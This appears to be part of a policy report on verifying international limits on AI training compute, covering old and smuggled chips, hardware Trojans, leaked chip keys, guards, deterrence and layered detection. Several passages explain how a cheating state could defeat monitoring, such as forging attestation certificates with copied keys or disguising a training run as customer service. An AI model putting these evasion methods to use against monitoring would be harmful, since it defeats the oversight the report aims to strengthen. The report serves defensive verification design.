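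Old chips wear out, and owners scrap them when newer ones do the same work with less electricity. But Epoch AI notes that demand for AI chips continues to exceed supply, which gives owners a reason to keep old ones running or resell them. If owners scrapped half of the remaining old chips every three years, today's 20.2 million would take about 23 years to fall below 100,000. Replacing them all at once at $30,000 each would cost about $600 billion, and factories would have to make the replacements in addition to the chips customers already want.

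How much the old chips matter depends on the purpose of the rule. If a state mainly fears falling behind its rival, a secret training run on old chips becomes less worrying as the declared computing on both sides grows. But if it fears what a model trained with 10^26 operations could do, the danger is the same however many compliant chips exist. Most proposals with a fixed threshold seem to address the second worry. Under those proposals, waiting for new chips has to be combined with monitoring, sealing or destroying the old ones.

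Chips that have already disappeared are the hardest to cover. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing in China. The owners will not volunteer to install a software update or have technicians fit a tap, and the chips will never gain features they weren't built with. If one actor gathered the equivalent of 660,000 H100s and could make them work together as efficiently as the example cluster, they would finish the forbidden run in less than five days.

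## How well each holds against a state that cheats

A state may be able to decide who guards a data center and force a chip's designer to hand over its keys. Smugglers can hide chips, but they cannot do either of those things. Ansari distinguishes between commercial, non-state and nation-state opponents, and a mechanism that stops one may do little against another.

### A smuggler, a company and a state

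A smuggler has the chip but little else. Extracting a secret key from it or disabling its locks takes skilled work on each chip. A mechanism holds against smugglers if that work costs more than the chip will sell for, and an H100 costs about $30,000. The mechanism also has to travel with the chip, so taps and power meters don't work against smugglers.

A company controls the building too, so it can change the wiring and the firmware. But its employees may talk, courts can fine it, and it usually has no influence over the chip's designer. Google is an exception because it designs its own TPUs, so a regulator who relied on a TPU's reports about Google's training runs would be trusting hardware from the company under investigation. For domestic rules and cooperative companies, Ansari suggests using the performance counters that chips already have, and would keep the enclosed guarantee processor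 for international agreements.

A state can cheat in every way a company can, and it can protect the people who do it. Cankaya's system overview assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies act together. Such a state can spend years practicing an attack and may be able to get the chip's maker to alter the hardware before sale.

Nobody has tried most of these mechanisms against a real attacker, so the table gives expectations rather than results.

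| Mechanism | Smuggler | Company | State that owns the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location pings | Holds, since silence is suspicious | Holds, but reveals nothing about use | Fails if the state has copies of the chips' keys |
| Workload certificates | Fails, since the chip need not report | Holds with seals and inspections | Doubtful without constant guarding |
| Licenses that lapse | Holds if the locks are in the circuits, less surely in firmware | Holds | Holds only if the state had no influence on the chip's design or manufacture |
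| Network taps with re-execution | No use | Holds if the wiring is complete | May hold while the guards stay |
| Power meters | No use | Reveals large runs | Reveals large runs while the guards stay |
| Interlocks in tamper-responsive enclosures | Holds if the chip ships sealed | Holds | Holds for an unknown time |

The last column also depends on which state is cheating. Nvidia is an American company, so Washington has more reason to trust reports from Nvidia chips in China than Beijing has to trust reports from those in Texas. A treaty between the two countries would need both sets of reports.

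### What someone could change in a chip

According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), users of confidential computing trust at least three things: that the design is secure, that the factory followed it, and that the chip's secret key did not leak during manufacture. A state with influence over the maker could make any of these assumptions false.

Chip designers buy many circuit blocks from other companies, and one could contain a hidden function. At the factory, someone could edit the masks that print the circuits or change the chemicals. Later, someone could put a different piece of silicon into the package. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of hardware Trojans (malicious changes to a circuit) mostly in the early stages of design and manufacturing. A buyer who finds a Trojan after installing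 the chips cannot repair it with a software update.

Modern AI chips have plenty of room to hide such a change. A backdoor of 1,000 transistors would be one 80-millionth of the transistors in an H100. An expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* says that more complicated chips need more debug modes to get them working, and that some of these modes can expose secret keys. He also expects a package of chiplets from several vendors to be roughly as secure as its least secure chiplet.

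Some alterations add no transistors. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers built a Trojan by changing only the dopants, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. The layout stayed the same, and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change.

A leaked key would be even harder to detect, because copying it leaves no mark on the chip. A state with copies of the keys to all 100,000 chips in the example cluster could use a program to produce validly signed certificates saying the chips were running customer service while they trained a forbidden model. Taking the chips apart would not reveal the deception, because each would match its design exactly.

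*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ways to detect or prevent such tampering and concludes that none gives enough protection alone. Two obstacles are the complexity of manufacturing and the secrecy of the industry. The paper recommends combining several methods, with the strictest checks for the most critical chips. Neutral third parties would do the checking, using data-sharing methods that protect trade secrets.

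Having neutral inspectors check how chips are designed and made would probably make tampering harder. One company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips, so an agreement with that company would cover most of them. But the inspectors would need to see designs and production methods that companies hide even from their own customers, and each rival state would have to believe that the other had not recruited any of the inspectors.

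### Physical access

In 2025, TEE.fail and related academic work showed that people with physical access to a machine can defeat commercial confidential computing. A state that owns the data center has unlimited physical access, laboratories, and spare machines to practice on. An attestation from a chip there is therefore good evidence only if somebody has kept the state away from the hardware. This means on-chip verification also needs guards or seals, which removes part of its advantage over off-chip devices.

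Petrie's security blocks are less exposed because they hold no secret key. Petrie claims that putting thousands of them in each chip would defeat even sophisticated physical attacks. The claim is plausible for a state that buys its chips abroad, though nobody has tested it on a real chip. A state that controls the designer could more easily defeat the blocks by adding a single bypass to the design, which would then be in every chip from the start.

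### The precedent from arms control

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. To confirm that an object is a warhead, they have to measure its radiation, but the raw measurements would reveal how the warhead works. The two sides need a machine that reads the measurements and reveals only whether the object is a warhead. The host state must be sure that the machine leaks nothing else, and the inspectors must be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to approve a fake.

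According to Cankaya, researchers have tried for three decades to build verification electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. CIVET, which gives a yes-or-no output, runs jointly written software on hardware simple enough to inspect fully. TRIS, a similar system, uses custom hardware to perform one logical operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. Cankaya quotes a review that found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

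This is strong evidence against relying on a whole AI chip. If specialists could not agree on anything much more complex than a minimal circuit, they are unlikely to agree on a chip with 80 billion transistors. It is weaker evidence against small security processors, which need only a tiny fraction of that complexity. AI verification can also tolerate some errors that warhead inspection cannot. Missing one forbidden request among billions does little harm, whereas leaking one warhead design is a disaster.

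The comparison is less favorable for the auditing environments that check the Prover's records. Their machines handle model weights and customer data, and the Verifier controls some of these machines. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter, so these environments have to meet almost the same standard as a warhead measurement while running far more complicated software.

### Open designs, older factories and scanning

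Supporters of on-chip verification reply that the industry could make chips easier to check. Ansari reports a recommendation to build the guarantee processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for a root of trust. Baker and colleagues go further and propose developing open, heavily vetted designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, then getting the makers of leading AI chips to adopt them.

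Anyone could search an open design for flaws, which should make it safer over time. But the rest of the AI chip would remain secret, and a hidden circuit there might bypass the open part. Publishing the design also does not show that the factory followed it.

Older manufacturing processes help with the second problem. They print larger transistors, which are easier to photograph and compare with the design, and many more countries have factories that can use them. However, an AI chip made this way would be far too slow to compete. The approach suits a small separate processor that monitors the AI chip, such as the guarantee processor, which is an off-chip device.

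To check the AI chip itself, inspectors would have to scan finished chips. Baker and colleagues list a key step as an open research problem, which is determining whether a scan of a chip's layout matches the code in which engineers described the circuit. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by the blockchain research organization Flashbots, calls the supply chain the biggest obstacle to a new generation of secure hardware.

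Drawing a sample is the easy part. Suppose a Prover needs altered chips in a tenth of the example cluster. If inspectors choose 29 chips at random and take them apart, the chance that at least one is altered is

1 − 0.9^29 ≈ 95%

At $30,000 each, the 29 destroyed chips would cost $870,000. If the scan detects only half of the altered chips, the inspectors need to scan 59. If it can't detect the alteration at all, as may happen with changes to dopants, scanning more chips won't help.

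Destroying a chip to inspect it also causes disputes. A forum discussion, *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, points out that an inspector could then invent a finding that the maker can no longer disprove. A half-destroyed chip may not even be identifiable. The discussion proposes registering every chip in a batch and shuffling them using a public source of random numbers. The batch might also include some deliberately altered chips, recorded in a sealed commitment. These would show how often inspectors miss an alteration, but only for the kinds of alteration included.

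Together, these answers make a reasonable case for small, open security components that both sides can inspect, but they don't yet give either side a way to check that a whole AI chip from the other's supplier is trustworthy.

### Each side trusts its own chips

Harack and colleagues see promise in both on-chip and off-chip mechanisms, but expect external devices to be easier for rivals to inspect together. Cankaya is more skeptical, with a rule that neither side should trust any chip it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. The system overview recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states can both trust.

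Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* replaces the mutually trusted chip with an arrangement it calls "watching the watchers". Each side uses its own processors to check the other's, as in the Secure Gateway Device and the auditing environments. The two sides need to jointly inspect only the parts without digital logic, such as splitters and isolators (which let light through in only one direction). Inspectors can replace such a part on the spot and take it to a laboratory for closer examination.

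This avoids most of the problem that defeated the arms-control researchers, because nobody has to prove to a rival that a processor is trustworthy. But each side still needs processors that it trusts. Cankaya notes that securing the supply chain takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when a state only has to convince its own security agencies. The difficult parts include the signal processor that turns the light in a fiber into bits. The United States and China could probably secure their own supply chains, but a smaller state without chip factories would have to rely on an ally's chips.

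The cross-checks also depend on the processors failing in different ways. If the Prover's and the Verifier's machines run the same flawed software, the same trick will work on both. Cankaya therefore wants different suppliers, different hardware and as little shared code as possible. When two devices disagree, that alone doesn't show which is at fault. It is still an open question how to send an alarm that neither side can suppress.

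### Guards, cables and power lines

With off-chip verification, the two sides trust complex chips less but have to watch the building more. Cankaya would have them continuously monitor:

- who enters the data center and which devices they touch
- the cabling of the taps and sensors
- radio and sound emissions from the servers
- the outer perimeter

They would check other things at random intervals, including the optical parts, any seals, and whether each device came from its claimed maker.

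The monitoring could take a lot of people. Suppose a site needs five guarded positions around the clock, each with one person from either side. A week has 168 hours, so with 40-hour weeks each place needs 4.2 people:

5 positions × 2 sides × 4.2 people = 42 people per site

If all 20.2 million frontier AI chips were in clusters like the example, there would be about 200 sites and 8,500 guards, about thirty times the number of inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Smaller sites would require more guards. The salaries of 42 guards are small compared with the billions of dollars a cluster costs. Recruiting guards whom a hostile intelligence service cannot bribe or threaten is probably harder than paying them. Cankaya suggests mixing people of different backgrounds so that they watch one another.

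Every fiber has to be tapped, because a single untapped 400-gigabit fiber could carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in 20 seconds. Slower leaks matter much less. Cankaya considers it realistic to limit hidden signals sent through radio waves, sound or power lines to less than a kilobit a second. At one kilobit a second, the same model would take about 250 years to leave, though a one-page research finding of 3,000 characters could still get out in under half a minute.

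Meeting even that standard takes equipment that nobody yet makes in bulk. Manufacturers still assemble and test high-security power filters largely by hand. For radio, Cankaya proposes jammers that still let the Verifier's own sensors pick up signals, but nobody has yet demonstrated them for this use.

Cankaya's approach answers the objection about chips better than the on-chip proposals do, but it relies on a security operation that no two rivals have run at this scale. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a state finds guards or chips easier to corrupt. Bribing a guard compromises one building, while a backdoor in a chip design could compromise every building that uses the chip. But the state can try to corrupt guards on any day, whereas it has to alter a chip before the chip leaves the factory.

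### A cheat that fears being caught

Neither approach has to be perfect if the Prover wants to stay in the agreement. Cankaya takes this argument from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who described a "covert adversary", a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. Let p be the chance of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the gain from cheating. Cheating doesn't pay if

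p × C > G

To deter cheating, a state's loss if caught has to be more than 1.25 times its gain from cheating when the chance of detection is 80%, and more than ten times its gain when the chance is 10%.

A covert adversary also has to succeed every day. An open attacker can try as often as it likes, but a covert one loses everything the first time it fails. Suppose a Prover runs the forbidden job on a tenth of the example cluster, which takes 290 days, and the Verifier has an independent 1% chance of noticing each day. The chance of detection before the run ends is

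1 − 0.99^290 ≈ 95%

On the full cluster, the run takes 29 days, so the same daily chance of detection adds up to just 25%. However, such a large run should be much easier to notice on any given day. The calculation fails if the days aren't independent, for example if the Prover has found a permanent blind spot and is no more likely to be caught by day 290 than on day one.

Cankaya concedes that the Prover could build a copy of the verification system at home and practice until an attack works reliably. It would then have to defeat every layer at the same time and keep the captured devices producing believable records, since missing hashes would raise the alarm immediately. This would be difficult, but deterrence depends on the Prover's own estimate of p, so a state that wrongly believes it has found a perfect attack will go ahead.

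The argument also applies to the Verifier. A Verifier that tries to steal model weights through its monitoring devices risks ending the agreement and losing all access to the Prover's data centers.

Deterrence also requires a serious penalty for being caught. If other states would only protest, the penalty C is small, and even perfect detection changes little. The gain from cheating could be enormous if a government thinks that one model would give it a decisive military advantage. Covert-adversary reasoning is therefore most convincing for violations with moderate benefits, and less so for the kind of run that treaty members would most want to prevent.

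### Faults that look like cheating

A failed check may be the result of a software bug, and this is more likely when cheating is rare. Suppose a state has a 1% chance of cheating in a given year. The monitoring detects 80% of violations, but has a 5% chance each year of raising a false alarm about an honest state. Out of 1,000 such years, 10 would involve cheating, and 8 of those would set off the alarm. The 990 honest years would produce about 50 false alarms, so only about 14% of alarms would be due to cheating.

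Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against accusing a state on such evidence. But ignoring alarms lowers p in the deterrence formula, because the Prover faces no penalty when nobody acts on a detection.

The system overview proposes disclosure in agreed steps and asks that engineers test the equipment beforehand to learn which false alarms it typically produces. How to design an investigation that satisfies both sides is still an open question, and Cankaya asks specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological verification for advice.

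A rule about refusals to cooperate would help. In nuclear non-proliferation, other parties may presume that a state that refuses has something to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could treat refusal the same way, or define it as a procedural violation. A Prover that has failed a check would then have to open its records further or accept the blame. The rule needs a limit because a Verifier could otherwise use repeated false alarms to demand one secret after another.

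### A state that leaves openly

All of this assumes that the Prover cares about being caught. A government may instead decide that the agreement no longer serves its interests, expel the inspectors and start training. Other states would learn almost immediately from the taps and certificates that something had changed, but neither mechanism would slow the training run.

The warning might leave other governments hardly any time to respond. A state that could train efficiently across ten clusters like the one in the example would finish the forbidden run in less than three days.

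Blocking mechanisms can delay a cheating state if it cannot simply remove them. Slow links between groups of chips would not last long. If replacing the network equipment took two hours per server, 500 technicians could finish the example cluster in about six days. Interlocks on network cards would not last long either, unless a tamper-responsive enclosure protects them. A gateway at the edge of the building would not stop the training at all.

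Imperfect enclosures can still delay a state that cheats. If it could open only one in five without destroying the chips inside, it would be left with 20,000 working chips, and the run would take 145 days. A state that had practiced on spare enclosures would open more of them safely, so the delay might be much shorter than the designers expected.

Licensing built into the chip's circuits should resist cheating longest when the state had no influence on the chip's design. With weekly licenses, the example cluster would stop within seven days of a cutoff, unless the state had stockpiled licenses.

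Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort. If an agreement has gathered all the chips in monitored facilities, the operator can cut the power to each facility from a single point. They assess only technical feasibility, but sovereignty matters a great deal here because a state that has just left the agreement controls the building, the power supply and the operator. Outsiders could still stop selling it chips, or halt production, because so few factories make them. This would limit what the state could do in later years but would not affect the chips it already had.

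### What a second layer adds

Since every mechanism has some weakness, most proposals combine several. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers: on-chip features, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that a state determined to cheat could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that depend on people are available sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work if staff are loyal or frightened.

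The benefit of combining layers depends on whether they fail together. If two independent layers each miss 20% of violations, the share that gets past both is

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw that disables both:

0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 100% = 13.6%

The shared flaw more than triples the number of missed violations. Adding a third layer that has the same flaw, and also misses 20% of violations when it works, only reduces the share missed from 13.6% to 10.7%. A layer that misses half of all violations but does not share the flaw would reduce it to 6.8%. By this arithmetic, adding a mediocre whistleblower program could catch more violations than adding another good sensor with the same flaw.

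Verification methods that seem different can share flaws that are easy to overlook. Location pings and workload certificates both fail if the chip's maker leaks its keys. Taps, power meters and memory challenges use different physics but rely on the same guards. Certificates and re-execution could both accept a training run whose code was disguised as customer service. A state that cheats will look for these flaws, so the chance that a well-funded state finds one first matters more than the chance that one exists.

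On-chip and off-chip mechanisms work well together against a state that cheats, because to defeat both, the state would need influence over the chip's maker and the people guarding the building. Few states could be confident of having both kinds of influence without anyone noticing.

Additional layers also produce additional false alarms. Take two layers that each detect 80% of violations and each have a 5% chance a year of a false alarm, and suppose again that a state cheats in one year out of a hundred:

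| Rule for an accusation | Violations detected | Chance of a false alarm in an honest year | Chance that an accusation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Either of two layers | 96% | 9.75% | 9% |
| Both layers | 64% | 0.25% | 72% |

An agreement could use both two-layer rules. An alarm from either layer would start an investigation, but the Verifier would make a public accusation only if both layers raised alarms or the investigation found proof. These figures assume that the layers' false alarms are independent, but a power failure that disturbed the chips, taps and meters at once could cause false alarms in all of them.
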